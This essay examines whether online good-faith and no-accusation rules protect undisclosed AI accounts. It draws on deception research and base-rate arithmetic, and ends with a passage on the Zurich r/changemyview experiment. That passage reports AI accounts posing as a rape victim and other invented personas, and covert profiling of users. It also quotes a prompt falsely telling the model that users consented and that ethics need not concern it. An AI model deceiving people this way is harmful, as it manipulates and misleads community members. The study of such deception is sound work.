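# Good-faith rules in online communities and undisclosed AI participants

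## What good-faith rules say and what an undisclosed AI participant is

Under good-faith rules, members of an online community are expected to presume that other members have honest motives, or to read their words charitably. Wikipedia has a guideline called "Assume good faith", and the guidelines of Hacker News, a technology forum, use the same phrase. On r/changemyview, a Reddit debating community with about 3.8 million subscribers, members may not accuse each other of arguing in bad faith. Some communities also forbid members to call each other shills (people who take money to push a view while posing as ordinary members) or bots (automated accounts).

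Moderators wrote good-faith rules for human members, and several have said they did so because most accusations of bad faith are wrong. Language models can now write comments that readers take for a person's, and some accounts, called undisclosed AI participants, post them without saying so. A rule against voicing suspicion could protect these accounts as well as the honest members it was meant for. People disagree about how much this happens.

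During the 2024 US election season, Logan MacGregor, then an ordinary member of r/changemyview, noticed an account that kept appearing in threads where he was active. He first thought it was part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign, but its comments didn't fit that theory, and he concluded that it was a bot. Saying so in the thread would have risked breaking the community's Rule 3, which bans accusations of bad faith. The rules allowed him to message the moderators privately, but he did not. In March 2025, by then a moderator himself, he learned that the account belonged to an undisclosed experiment by University of Zurich researchers. In an interview with Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities, MacGregor blamed his own inaction and not Rule 3. He also doubted that the moderators, who were already behind on their reports, could have done much with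 his.

His choices that autumn correspond to the parts of a typical good-faith rule. A charity rule says members must answer the strongest plausible reading of what someone wrote. An accusation ban limits what members may say about each other in public. A report route is the private channel members are supposed to use to raise suspicions. Many communities state all three in a sentence or two, but the parts exist for different reasons and fail in different ways.

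### Charity rules

Under the Hacker News guidelines, as they stood in May 2026, members should respond to "the strongest plausible interpretation of what someone says", not a weaker one that is easier to criticise. The next sentence is "Assume good faith." Neighbouring guidelines show how to apply this by removing the personal remark from a comment and keeping the correction. For example, "That is idiotic; 1 + 1 is 2, not 3" becomes "1 + 1 is 2, not 3", and a member who wants to ask whether someone even read the article should write only that the article mentions the point.

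Hacker News's managers have mostly defended such rules by pointing to the quality of the discussion they produce. When the site added a line against "gratuitous negativity", Altman (2015), in *New Hacker News Guideline*, argued that shallow cynicism adds nothing of value to the community and detracts from actual work. He accepted criticism that was respectful and had some substance.

Under Wikipedia's guideline *Assume good faith* (April 2024 text), editors should assume that others "are not deliberately trying to hurt Wikipedia", even when their actions are harmful. The guideline's argument is that most people try to help the project, and that an encyclopedia open to all would otherwise have been doomed from the start. Editors should be especially patient with newcomers, because behaviour that looks hostile to experienced editors usually comes from not knowing the customs.

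Under the guideline, editors need not keep assuming good faith when there is obvious evidence against it, such as vandalism, and they may still criticise each other's work. On copyright, good faith means assuming that an editor intends to comply with the law and site policy, not that the editor has complied. Editors who upload images must document them, and others may delete an image if its documentation is inadequate. A community can therefore trust an editor's motives and still require documentation, which matters for any rule on disclosing AI use.

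Another reason for good-faith rules is that members are mostly anonymous to one another, as staff of the Boing Boing forum explain in *On the concept of "good faith"*. For them, good faith depends on whether a user genuinely believes what they are saying or has an ulterior motive. This test works well enough for trolls but fits an AI system badly, because it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to believe its own comment, and an operator (the person or organisation that runs the account) may have no ulterior motive beyond curiosity.

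These charity rules call for a fair answer to what a comment says. None of them alone prevents a member from asking whether a person wrote it, and the prohibition on voicing doubt comes from elsewhere.

### Accusation bans

Hacker News forbids "insinuations about astroturfing, shilling, brigading, foreign agents, and the like" on the grounds that such talk "degrades discussion and is usually mistaken". Astroturfing is faking grassroots support, and brigading is an organised pile-on. The list doesn't mention bots, but "and the like" could cover them, and the site's moderator, who posts as dang, has treated them as covered. Around 2019, dang named "bot", "shill" and "spy" among the labels members were applying to people whose views they disliked, and ruled out such accusations when made without evidence.

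Rule 3 of r/changemyview has grown over time. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) reproduced the rules from the community's wiki. That version only barred members from "accusing OP or anyone else of being unwilling to change their view", where OP is the member who opened the thread. The version in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023), which uses data from 2021 and 2022, also covers accusations "of arguing in bad faith". It adds that a member who doubts that someone is genuine should ask clarifying questions, and should message the moderators if the bad behaviour seems to continue. Neither version mentions bots or AI. *MoMoE* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted moderation, shortens the rule to "No bad-faith accusation" in a list of subreddit rules.

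By April 2025, however, the moderators expected members to read Rule 3 as covering accusations of AI use. The CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), which announced the Zurich experiment, began by explaining how members could discuss fake AI accounts "without violating Rule 3": the rule would not prevent such discussion in that post only. The same notice described undisclosed AI content and bots as already forbidden, and the moderators classed every comment from the experiment's accounts as a breach of Rule 5, which requires meaningful contributions. So a member who pointed out AI text in an ordinary thread could break Rule 3, even if the account that posted the text had itself broken a rule by doing so.

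Rule 3 is worded narrowly, so this reading of it is a stretch. Someone who uses a chatbot to phrase a sincerely held view is not arguing in bad faith, and "I think an AI wrote this" need not be an accusation of insincerity. But in a debate it nearly always sounds like one, and it has the same effect on the conversation. Musi and colleagues compared the early version of Rule 3 with the "freedom rule" from the theory of argument, under which parties must not prevent each other from advancing or doubting a standpoint. Telling an opponent that they will never change their mind, or that they are a machine, is a way of leaving the argument while appearing to win it.

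Other communities explicitly ban accusing people of being bots. On Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums, the moderators of one community explained an update to their civility rule in *A few words about Bots and Civility*. The community requires good-faith argument, and the rule treats "accusing another user of being a bot or paid actor" as a personal attack. The moderators wrote that everyone shares the fear of bots, and they described the server's automatic defences. They justified the ban on the grounds that real people "really do have radically different points of view", and that disagreeing with you does not make someone a bot or a troll.

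A ban on accusing others of bad faith can also leave room for accusations backed by evidence. In September 2024 the Privacy Guides forum, whose members compare privacy software, ruled against calling someone a planted shill "without any evidence" merely because they like a product the accuser dislikes. In its notice, *Regarding bad-faith arguments in the privacy community*, the forum classed such accusations as bad-faith arguments and warned that even casual use of these labels spreads distrust.

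Wikipedia takes this approach furthest. Editors may express doubts about another editor's conduct, but should support them with diffs, which show what an edit changed. Repeated allegations of bad motives without clear evidence can count as a personal attack, and the guideline warns of a "nasty cycle" of accusation and counter-accusation. It recommends addressing conduct and leaving motives out. This standard works for vandalism or a quarrel because the edit itself is the evidence. Authorship is harder to establish because a diff records what an account wrote and when, but provides little evidence of whether a person or a model composed it, unless the text itself makes that clear.

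Wikipedia's editors have also noticed that people can misuse a good-faith rule against each other. The guideline cautions against citing it "too aggressively", since telling someone to assume good faith implies that they have not. *Assume the assumption of good faith*, an essay by Wikipedia editors, describes an invented quarrel in which one editor points out that another has contradicted an earlier statement, and the other replies by quoting the guideline. The essay argues that pointing to something anyone can check involves no assumption about motives.

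Koshy and colleagues asked 798 users of r/changemyview to rate each of the five comment rules from 1 to 5. The lowest average was 3.5, for Rule 3, which bans accusations. The others scored between 4.1 and 4.5. Rule 3 was also the rule that the fewest respondents recognised when asked to pick the real rules from a list containing decoys. The researchers suggest that members may see it as unnecessary to the community's purpose. The survey predates the Zurich affair, so the lukewarm score cannot be a reaction to AI.

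### Report routes and the people who answer them

Members who may not voice a suspicion in public need another way to raise it. Hacker News gives them an email address and promises that staff will "look at the data". It also asks members not to announce that they have flagged a bad comment. The Lemmy moderators ask for a report, promise to investigate, and warn against abusing the system. On the Straight Dope Message Board, an older general forum, the *Rules for Great Debates and Elections at SDMB* direct anyone who suspects a rule violation to the report button on the post.

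In 2023 dang said the staff look into suspicions that users email to them partly because fighting abuse is one of their main functions, and partly because "we owe it to users" in exchange for keeping such accusations out of the threads. On that view, banning accusations is fair only if reporting works. If staff don't read the reports, or can't tell whether the suspicions are correct, members have given up the ability to raise them publicly and received nothing in return.

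A small staff reviews reports on Hacker News, while on Reddit, Discord and Facebook groups this work is done mostly by volunteers. They write and enforce their own community's rules, and the company enforces a shorter set across the whole platform. Comments that members report enter a queue, where a moderator removes or approves them. On r/changemyview, the moderators usually post a public reason for a removal, hear appeals, and settle larger questions by consensus. The team had 19 members when Koshy and colleagues collected some 441,000 comments over twelve weeks in 2021, or more than 5,000 a day. MacGregor, who went through the queue before his day job, spoke of tens of thousands a day. In a small pilot with four of the volunteers, two moderators judging the same comment disagreed 14 percent of the time.

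In that pilot, moderators saw each comment with the comment above it and the original post, and they needed more context in only a few cases to decide whether it broke a rule. That is plausibly enough to judge rudeness or an off-topic joke, but it is much less clear that it would show who wrote the comment, or whether an AI did. Hacker News staff can also consult voting histories and patterns of site access, though those records were useful mainly for finding coordinated accounts.

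Moderators share the members' worry about false accusations, such as calling a human's own writing AI-generated or a human account a bot. Replying to complaints in the thread *AI posts on this website*, a moderator of the forums for the programming language Swift described regularly removing posts from language-model bots. Most were obvious, but some borderline posts stayed up out of caution, and the moderator later became convinced that they were AI. The moderator expected the bots to become more credible but said the policy would remain to "err on the side of not accusing a real person". Reporting a suspicion privately thus spares innocent members a public accusation, but the moderator who receives the report may reasonably do nothing, as a charitable member would.

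### The earlier dispute over shills and state-run accounts

Hacker News members argued about hidden participants well before AI text became the main concern. In the late 2010s they suspected companies and governments, especially China's, and members objected that the ban on insinuations ignored how well such actors hide their involvement.

Around 2019, dang replied that the staff had investigated repeatedly and found no evidence that Chinese agents were manipulating the site. They found that the readership was more than 90 percent Western, with a minority who had grown up in China, worked there or married into Chinese families, and who saw the news differently. According to dang, members respond conversationally to a view slightly different from their own, but with suspicion to one that is very different. New accounts made this worse. A long-time reader, hurt by hostile comments about China,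 would register to answer them, and regular members would see a new account with pro-Chinese opinions and take its owner for a paid agent.

Some of these people left the site after facing a crowd of accusers. Even clearing someone did harm, because it meant going through their posting history in public, which dang called "sickening" while doing it for one user. Careless accusations also made real abuse harder to find.

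One user answered that state actors are fairly good at leaving no trace. dang replied that nobody could falsify the hypothesis of a manipulator who leaves no trace, and that anyone who reasons this way has only their own preconceptions to go by. The site would ask for some evidence, and the bar was not very high, but an opposing opinion did not count as evidence.

dang gave a longer defence in 2021, comparing the staff's investigations to digging up a garden in search of surveillance devices and always finding only dirt, roots and worms. According to dang, the private data looked just like the public data, with people who had been commenting for years on programming languages and occasionally a favourite diner. In the same discussion, a user recalled a German television report on a study that had named suspected Twitter bots. The reporters contacted one and found a pensioner with strong opinions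 and plenty of free time.

Accusations look the same, dang argues, whether the public record plainly refutes them or is inconclusive, so whatever produces them does not respond to the facts. If that is right, an accusation gives readers almost no reason to become more suspicious of the account. This is a good argument against trusting accusers, but it does not show how many hidden manipulators there are. Another user objected along these lines, saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence and that governments have every reason to be interested. By 2023 dang was writing that there must "obviously" be some abuse that leaves no trace in the data, and that nobody knows how much.

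Dang imagined a "Sufficiently Smart Manipulator" that no technical measure can catch. A community facing one could give up, or it could become good at answering bad arguments with better ones and false claims with true information. Dang argued that it should want to do the second anyway, and that it would then hardly matter who is speaking. Dang was not fully confident that this would work and invited readers to find the flaw.

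The moderators' evidence deserves weight because only they had access to the private records, but it is testimony. When dang put the accuracy of users' suspicions about corporate manipulation "far below 0.1%", this was a figure of speech rather than a published count. The proposal also addresses a particular fear, that hidden actors will make people believe false things. Both sides of the quarrel assumed that a person was typing, and even a paid commenter can be persuaded, embarrassed or befriended. Members who come to a forum for human company lose something when a machine answers them, even if everything it posts is true. The moderators of r/changemyview made that complaint in 2025 when they called their community "a decidedly human space".

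### From grammar help to autonomous agents

"Using AI" on a forum covers very different conduct. In the mildest cases, a member writes a comment and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar or structure. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in evidence-based charity, the user midtermist12 defended this kind of help after readers gave a post unusual scrutiny because it "felt AI-ish". The user argued that such suspicion hurts people like the non-native speaker with something to say, the expert who struggles to organise an argument, and the parent with half an hour to spare. This is one person's complaint, not a measurement. Still, a ban on accusations ought to protect these people, and communities disagree about whether they have done anything wrong. Hacker News now bars AI-edited comments as well as AI-generated ones.

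Further along, a member asks a chatbot for a reply and pastes in the result. A person still runs the account and can answer for it, though they may not have thought the argument through. Disputes over such cases tend to be about how much the AI did and how open the member was about it. In a 2026 dispute on the Open Robotics forum, one member told another that "maybe 99%" of their work, including their blog, came from a language model and that they were silent about it. A third member, in *Guidelines Must be Updated*, saw this as a pile-on against a young contributor. This member said that the contributor had not been silent, and that a critic who meant to help would simply have pointed out that the project's description lacked a statement on AI use. They were arguing about how much the human had done, what the human had disclosed, and whether raising it in public was an attack, not about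 whether a human was involved at all.

In the next case, an AI system writes the text and a human only checks it. The Zurich researchers had a model write all of their comments on r/changemyview and reviewed each one for harm, so readers were debating the model rather than the researchers.

The most autonomous kind of participant is the AI agent, a system that reads, decides and posts by itself over many steps with little or no human review. Its operator may set a goal and then check on it occasionally or not at all. Some of the older remedies work less well against agents. The software will fluently answer a clarifying question of the kind Rule 3 recommends, and a moderator's private warning may never reach a person.

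An account is an undisclosed AI participant when an AI does the writing and the other members do not know. An account whose owner only uses AI to correct grammar does not qualify, while an unlabelled AI agent clearly does. An account whose owner pastes in AI text may or may not qualify, depending on how much of its output is pasted and whether the owner admits it. These mixed cases also make it harder to say what counts as a false accusation. If someone calls a member a bot because of a pasted reply, the accusation is false in that a person runs the account, but an AI did write the reply. A moderator who receives that report has to decide whether the community's rules were meant to cover the account or the text.

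## Theory: why a rule made for honest people can protect a hidden machine

The people who wrote good-faith rules did not have to decide whether they were trusting an account or a text, because a person stood behind both. The argument that these rules now protect undisclosed AI participants starts from that assumption:

1. Good-faith rules tell members to presume that a comment makes sense and that its author has an honest motive. They also depend on an unstated presumption that the author is human.
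2. Among people these presumptions are usually correct, and members who make them understand each other better and spend less time on suspicion.
3. They are usually correct partly because writing takes a person time, because people have reputations to lose, and because people can change their minds.
4. An AI account may have none of these limits.
5. Readers rarely begin to doubt an account unless something prompts them, and an accusation ban removes one of the prompts, a warning from another member.
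6. An undisclosed AI participant therefore receives trust that the community meant for honest people, and tends to keep it unless the report route works.

Decades of research support the claims about human conversation, but the claims about AI accounts are mostly inferences from that research. How much they matter depends on how common such accounts are.

### Why the presumptions work among people

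The philosopher Paul Grice showed how much ordinary understanding depends on assuming that other people's words have a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?" Taken literally, this is a question about ability, but the hearer usually just closes the door, because a request makes sense in that situation and a question about ability does not. Under Grice's Cooperative Principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point, and hearers interpret them on the assumption that they do. *Grice's System*, a course handout, lists the more specific maxims under this principle, including one against saying what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Hearers therefore presume some honesty when they work out what a speaker means.

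Philosophers of language reached a similar view, called the principle of charity. W. V. O. Quine warned translators that when a speaker seems to say something startlingly false, the likely cause is a hidden difference in language. Lander University's notes on the principle also describe Donald Davidson's version, in which interpreters look for as much logic and truth in a speaker's words as they reasonably can. Under the related principle of humanity, interpreters try to make the speaker as intelligible as possible.

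Interpreting a speaker charitably does not require trusting them. Readers have to assume that even a liar's words make sense in order to understand the lie. This assumption therefore works about as well on AI text, which follows the same conventions as the human writing that models learn from. If good-faith rules have a weakness here, it is in what readers go on to assume about the writer.

*Truth-Default Theory* (2014), by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, gives the best-known account of why people assume that others are honest. It argues that people believe what they hear, often without the possibility of deceit coming to mind. In one experiment he describes, fewer than 5 percent of participants mentioned thinking about honesty without being prompted. Levine thinks this readiness to believe, which earlier researchers had treated as a flaw, serves people well, because checking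 every message would make cooperation impossibly slow and because most people are honest most of the time. When researchers asked a national sample of 1,000 people how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, the most common answer was none, and a few prolific liars accounted for most of the lies.

People also gain little from trying harder to catch liars by their manner. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* puts their average accuracy across laboratory studies at just under 54 percent, when guessing would give about 50. Suspicion helps people catch lies, but it makes them worse at recognising honest speakers. Levine's *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021) reports that the gains and losses roughly cancel out in experiments. In a community where nearly everyone is honest, the losses would outweigh the gains. This is the theoretical case for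 good-faith rules, and it agrees with what moderators have said about their members' accusations.

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) extend Levine's idea to whether a speaker is human, a question neither Levine nor Grice was writing about. They propose that people assume fluent, responsive conversation comes from a human unless something makes them suspicious. A practice Levine describes makes this plausible. Psychologists often have an assistant pose as a volunteer in their experiments, and the real volunteers almost never suspect it.

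*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) offers more direct evidence. Participants who were told nothing about AI use formed similar impressions of the sender to participants who knew that the sender had written the message alone. When the researchers raised the possibility of AI use without settling it, participants judged the sender more harshly. From the groups' average impressions, the researchers estimated that this last group responded as if there were a 19 percent chance that AI wrote the message. The messages had a known human sender, so the study shows that people overlook AI help, which is a smaller mistake than failing to notice that there is no human sender. Readers may also have become more alert since the study.

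A rival explanation for people's trust would weaken the argument. As Stel and van Dijk (2021) describe it in *Response*, people use reliable cues when they have them and otherwise make an "educated guess" based on the fact that most communication is honest. If so, readers should become more suspicious on their own as AI accounts become common, whatever the rules let other members say. On Levine's account, they will keep trusting until something prompts them to stop.

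### What an AI account lacks

Writing takes a person time, which limits how much any one member can post and gives readers some evidence that the writer cares about the subject. An AI system can produce four careful paragraphs in seconds, and its operator can run many accounts at once. Members who follow a charity rule look for the strongest plausible interpretation of a comment, which takes longer than dismissing it, so they may spend far more time on an AI comment than its operator did.

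Readers may also get worse at detection the more they do it. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) attributes a decline in people's detection accuracy over time to the effort of sustained analysis, which leads them to use quicker, less accurate rules of thumb. Paid commenters and spammers could already post in bulk before language models, but the cost of wages limited paid commenting, and most spam did not deserve a thoughtful answer.

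Reputation is also a weaker constraint on an AI account. Levine argues that societies control lying more by deterrence than by detection, through prohibitions from parents, religions and legal systems. Deterrence requires someone the community can punish. A member who has posted under one name for ten years has standing to lose, but an operator who loses an account can open another. Anonymous people can do the same, and dang found that honest people on Hacker News open new accounts too. A company that openly runs an AI agent does have a reputation to protect, so the problem comes more from operators nobody can identify than from AI itself.

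The remaining reason for good faith is that the other side might learn something, which is the purpose of r/changemyview. In *On Disagreement, Again*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a rock painted with words that make it seem to be a creature listening carefully. He concludes that because there is no evidence that the rock listened, people should treat it like any other painted rock and give its claims less weight.

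The comparison only partly fits a language model, which does respond to the details of an objection and may concede the point. But if the operator's instructions stay the same and the system keeps no memory of the exchange, it may make the same claim in the next thread. Some AI agents do keep records of past conversations, and many people never change their minds. Other readers can also learn from a good reply to a machine. Still, a member who spends an evening trying to persuade a machine they believe is a person has usually been misled about what the effort could achieve.

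### What prompts readers to doubt

Levine lists five kinds of trigger that can end the presumption of honesty, and acknowledges there are others. A reader may see a motive for lying, notice a dishonest manner, find that a message contradicts itself, find that it contradicts known facts, or be warned by a third party.

Several of these are likely to work poorly against an AI account. Its manner is usually fluent and polite, and a competent model seldom contradicts itself within a short comment. Readers cannot easily see a motive when they do not know the account has an operator. Facts remain useful when a comment makes a checkable claim, but many comments offer only opinions or personal experience. Warnings from other members could still help, but an accusation ban forbids them in public.

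This is the strongest link between the rule and the protection of hidden machines, but warnings only reduce people's tendency to believe and don't eliminate it. They also make people less likely to believe whoever is named, guilty or not. Participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* judged a sender more harshly when AI use was only a possibility, and an accusation in a thread raises that possibility about a particular person in front of everyone in the conversation. The ban prevents this harm whether or not AI accounts are common.

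Research on human liars gives some reason for caution about the clarifying questions that Rule 3 recommends. People who hear someone being questioned become more likely to believe that person but no better at judging whether the person is honest, which Levine calls the probing effect. However, experts who could freely question people who might have cheated on a task were right more than 90 percent of the time. They drew out informative answers about what had happened, which a forum member can seldom do with an anonymous account. If the probing effect also holds for AI, a routine question and a smooth answer may make the account more credible.

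### How often a suspicion is right

How much useful information a ban on accusations discards depends on the base rate, the share of comments that are AI-written. Suppose, for illustration, that readers flag 70 percent of AI comments and 10 percent of human ones.

In a community where 5 percent of comments are AI-written, 1,000 comments include 50 from AI and 950 from people. If readers flag 35 of the AI comments and 95 of the human ones, 35 of their 130 flags are correct, or about 27 percent. If 30 percent of comments are AI-written, readers who flag each kind at the same rates will flag 210 of 300 AI comments and 70 of 700 human ones, and 75 percent of their flags will be correct. The percentage rises only because more of the comments are AI-written.

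By the same figures, trusting everyone is the better policy when fewer than one comment in eight is AI-written, if a missed AI comment counts the same as a false accusation. In a model by Park and Levine, overall accuracy is the accuracy on honest messages times their share, plus the accuracy on lies times theirs. When the model is applied to authorship, a reader who assumes every comment is human is right 95 percent of the time at the 5 percent base rate, while the illustrative flaggers are right only 89 percent of the time. At 30 percent, the trusting reader is right 70 percent of the time and the flaggers 84 percent. Most people would probably consider a false accusation worse than a missed AI comment, which raises the threshold above one in eight.

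One in eight is also the point at which half of these readers' flags would be correct. Hacker News defends its ban partly by saying that insinuations are usually mistaken, but above one in eight that would no longer be true of suspicions about AI. A community could reach that point while nearly all its members were still honest people, because one operator can post without limit.

The case for a ban therefore weakens as AI text spreads, because the ban keeps more true information out of the thread. But it weakens less than the percentages imply. Each human comment still has a 10 percent chance of being falsely flagged at either base rate, and an honest member who is accused gets little comfort from knowing that most other accusations are now correct.

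All this also assumes that readers are fairly good at spotting AI. After the group chats that Yan and colleagues studied, participants identified 32 percent of AI teammates as AI and mistook 28 percent of the humans for AI. At those rates, a flag would raise the probability that a comment is AI-written from 5 percent to just under 6, or from 30 percent to 33. Almost half of all comments would have to be AI-written before most flags were correct. Forum members who choose to report something after seeing an account for weeks may do better than study participants asked to judge every teammate. If they do not, the moderators' objection to accusations holds even if AI text becomes much more common.

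### Combining reports

A weak suspicion can still be useful if moderators can combine it with others. Under the illustrative rates, a flag is seven times as likely on an AI comment as on a human one, so each independent flag multiplies the odds by seven. At a 5 percent base rate, the odds start at 1 to 19. Three flags multiply them by 343, to about 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95 percent.

| Share of comments that are AI-written | One flag | Two independent flags | Three independent flags |
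|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 72% | 95% |
| 30% | 75% | 95% | 99% |

The table assumes that the people who flagged the comment were the only ones who judged it. If 30 people read it carefully and only three flagged it, the result suggests that a human wrote it. With these error rates, about three of the 30 would flag a human comment and about 21 would flag an AI one. Moderators who count reports without considering how many people read the comment will tend to suspect their most widely read members.

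Real flags are also not independent, because readers share the same mistaken ideas about how AI writes. In the study by Yan and colleagues, people relied on speed, fluency and a scripted quality, which were only weakly related to who was really an AI. Words such as "disagree" were also characteristic of the comments people wrote when they took a teammate for an AI or misidentified one. This resembles dang's complaint that members accuse people whose views they dislike. Levine finds that people judging whether someone is lying also tend to make the same mistakes about the same speakers, believing smooth liars and doubting awkward but honest people.

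Suppose, as an extreme case, that one human comment in ten is in a style that every reader mistakes for AI, and no reader ever flags the rest. Each reader still has a false-flag rate of 10 percent, but any human comment that gets one flag will get three. If readers also all flag the same AI comments, the second and third flags add no information, and the probability that a flagged comment is AI stays at 27 percent. Real cases will fall between 27 and 95 percent, and a moderator usually cannot tell where.

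Public accusations make the problem worse, since anyone who reads one has received Levine's third-party warning. When ten people in a thread agree, nine of them may be reacting to one person's suspicion. Private reports avoid this if members do not discuss them first. Hacker News asks members not to announce their flags, which has that advantage whatever its original purpose. Reports are stronger evidence when they come from different threads and concern different comments, and stronger still when they cite a fact that someone can check.

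This is why a working report route differs so much from a bare ban. If three members of r/changemyview had each noticed the account that bothered Logan MacGregor, under a bare ban each would have had a weak suspicion, reasonably decided it was probably wrong, and never learned about the other two. With a report route, one moderator would have seen all three messages and could have compared them with the account's history. According to Levine, people mostly discover everyday lies well afterwards, through a confession or outside evidence, so it matters that somebody keeps the early suspicions until the evidence arrives. The moderator may also have better tools than the members. Yan and colleagues found reliable differences between AI and human behaviour in the conversations they studied, and software could use those differences even though the participants did not.

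A report route that nobody reads or uses loses this information just as a bare ban does.

### "Assume Bad Faith"

In *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, Zack Davis would give up the presumption of honesty altogether. He defines bad faith as a difference between someone's apparent reasons for doing something and their real ones, and he thinks hidden motives are everywhere, including in people who are unaware of them. As evidence, he points out that people settle a question quickly when nothing but the answer is at stake. If you think a concert is on Thursday and a friend tells you the website says Friday, you change your mind at once. Davis infers that when a disagreement persists, something besides the search for the right answer is usually going on.

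Davis recommends two ways of arguing under these conditions. Most people should usually stick to what was said and treat the speaker's intentions as off-topic, which he says keeps most of the benefits of assuming good faith. If the other side keeps stonewalling, a skilled arguer can suggest a specific hidden motive and let them answer it, since a general charge of "bad faith" is too vague to address. In practice this is close to a ban on accusations, though Davis reaches it without presuming that anybody is honest.

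Many people who replied to *Assume Bad Faith* dispute the premise. One commenter points out that supporters of rival interpretations of quantum mechanics would not agree in an afternoon, because the evidence is complicated and they start from different beliefs. Another compares discussion to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best over time by cooperating as long as the other does. On this view, honest argument is cooperation, and a community should expect it and exclude people who persistently refuse. A later reviewer argues that Davis leaves out one purpose of assuming good faith, which is to interrupt spirals of distrust during a conflict.

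The repeated-game defence works well among regular members but poorly against a hidden operator. It requires that players recognise each other in the next round and lose something by being excluded, and neither condition holds when an operator can return under a new name. The point about spirals of distrust remains sound, because it concerns the harm that suspicious people do to each other, and a community with some AI accounts can suffer that harm just as easily.

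Davis's advice to answer only the text suits an AI account well. One reply objects that someone who argues this way seems to treat the other person as a "non-sentient text generator". That may be a fair complaint about how to treat a person, but it is much weaker when the description is nearly accurate. The alternative, naming a specific motive, works less well with an AI account because the relevant motive may be the operator's. An AI agent can deny having an agenda without any information about why somebody set it running.

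The most serious objection here concerns time. One commenter wrote that if you promise to consider everything someone says, a bad actor can "tie you up indefinitely" by continuing to say new things. Others answered that anyone can end a conversation by saying it is going in circles. The commenter replied that the hard part is deciding when to leave, which depends on the kind of speaker. A biased person may be persuaded by a strong argument, so making one can be worth the effort, but a deliberate deceiver will respond with another distraction.

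An argument between two people eventually ends because someone gets tired. Tiredness won't end an argument with an account that can reply at any hour at almost no cost. Members can use Davis's method to answer such an account, but neither that method nor a charity rule gives them a reason to stop. They need permission to leave an exchange without justifying it, which burdens honest people little and doesn't require anyone to guess whether the other party is a person or a machine.

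Davis returned to the subject in *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* (2026), where he compares believing a person to believing a barometer. You rely on a barometer because you expect its reading to match the air pressure, and goodwill plays no part. Even if you suspect that someone has mislabelled it, you can learn from it as long as you have some idea how the labels are wrong. Davis writes that he wants readers to think his words through and tell him about his mistakes, rather than trust him. One person replied that this already sounds cooperative, and that reporting your beliefs honestly is itself a form of cooperation.

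Relying on a barometer is a good model for relying on an AI account's factual claims, since neither involves loyalty or mutual obligation. But readers must know roughly how the source goes wrong. Members who believe they are reading a retired nurse will correct for a retired nurse's errors and biases. If the author is a language model with instructions they have never seen, they will make the wrong corrections.

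### Judging the content, whoever wrote it

A related view holds that the author does not matter. *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, a post against the Hacker News rule, argues that dismissing an insightful comment because AI helped write it is a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an argument by its origin. The post adds that people already use search engines and spell-checkers, that the ban disadvantages non-native speakers, and that nobody can enforce it reliably. It argues that the real problem is low-effort comments, which the site's other rules already cover. Dang's answer to the Sufficiently Smart Manipulator relied on much the same idea.

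A reader who can check the steps of a strict argument, such as a proof or a bug report, does not need to know anything about its author to judge it. A commenter on The Motte, another discussion forum, made the same point about deceitful people in a reply to *Assume Bad Faith*. He wrote that a poster's motives do not make a good argument invalid, but they are still relevant to how far a reader should change their mind, because the weight of evidence depends on how it came about.

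That qualification covers much of what people post. One of the LessWrong replies gives the example of someone who says they have eaten calamari. Nobody else can check this, so its value depends entirely on whether the speaker is in a position to know and willing to tell the truth. The same is true of posts about what a treatment felt like or how a landlord behaved. When an AI system presents such an experience as its own, no experience lies behind the statement, and readers can't discover that from the content, however closely they read it. The number of people who hold a view is also information. Recommendations of a product from ten independent members are stronger evidence than recommendations from ten accounts with one operator, even if the comments are identical.

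The post's own defence has a similar limit. It argues that someone who uses AI to express their idea more clearly is still taking part in a human conversation, because the thought and intention remain theirs. This is a reasonable case for tolerating help with grammar, and perhaps much more, but it doesn't extend to an AI agent, because no member had the thought before the software posted it.

Judging by content also assumes that members have time to judge. Readers used to be able to skip a low-effort comment after a line or two because the writing was visibly careless. An AI system can give a pointless comment the structure and polish of a considered one, so a reader may have to finish it to find out that it was not worth reading.

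## Field experiment: AI accounts on r/changemyview, 2024 to 2025

Most of the research behind the theory concerns people judging other people, but the University of Zurich experiment placed undisclosed AI participants in r/changemyview for four months. The community banned accusations of bad faith but let members report their suspicions. Nobody seemed to object to the AI accounts, and the researchers drew a conclusion from that. They chose r/changemyview because members post opinions there for others to argue against. A poster who changes their mind, even in part, awards the commenter a "delta", which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

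### How the accounts worked

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unsigned draft written during the experiment. Their software looked for new posts that it could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would match the community's style.

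The system wrote 16 replies to each post, and a judge model chose one through a knockout tournament. One of the accounts then posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher read each comment to make sure it was not harmful or unethical. This review can also matter legally, because some disclosure rules are less strict for reviewed text.

The software searched users' histories without their consent. In the profiling prompt, the researchers told the model that these users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media quoted the prompt in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

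The researchers forbade the models to lie about facts and real events but allowed them to "make up a persona", according to planned prompts quoted by Willison (2025) in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. One account invented a Hispanic wife and an immigration history for her family. The CMV Mod Team told members that other accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

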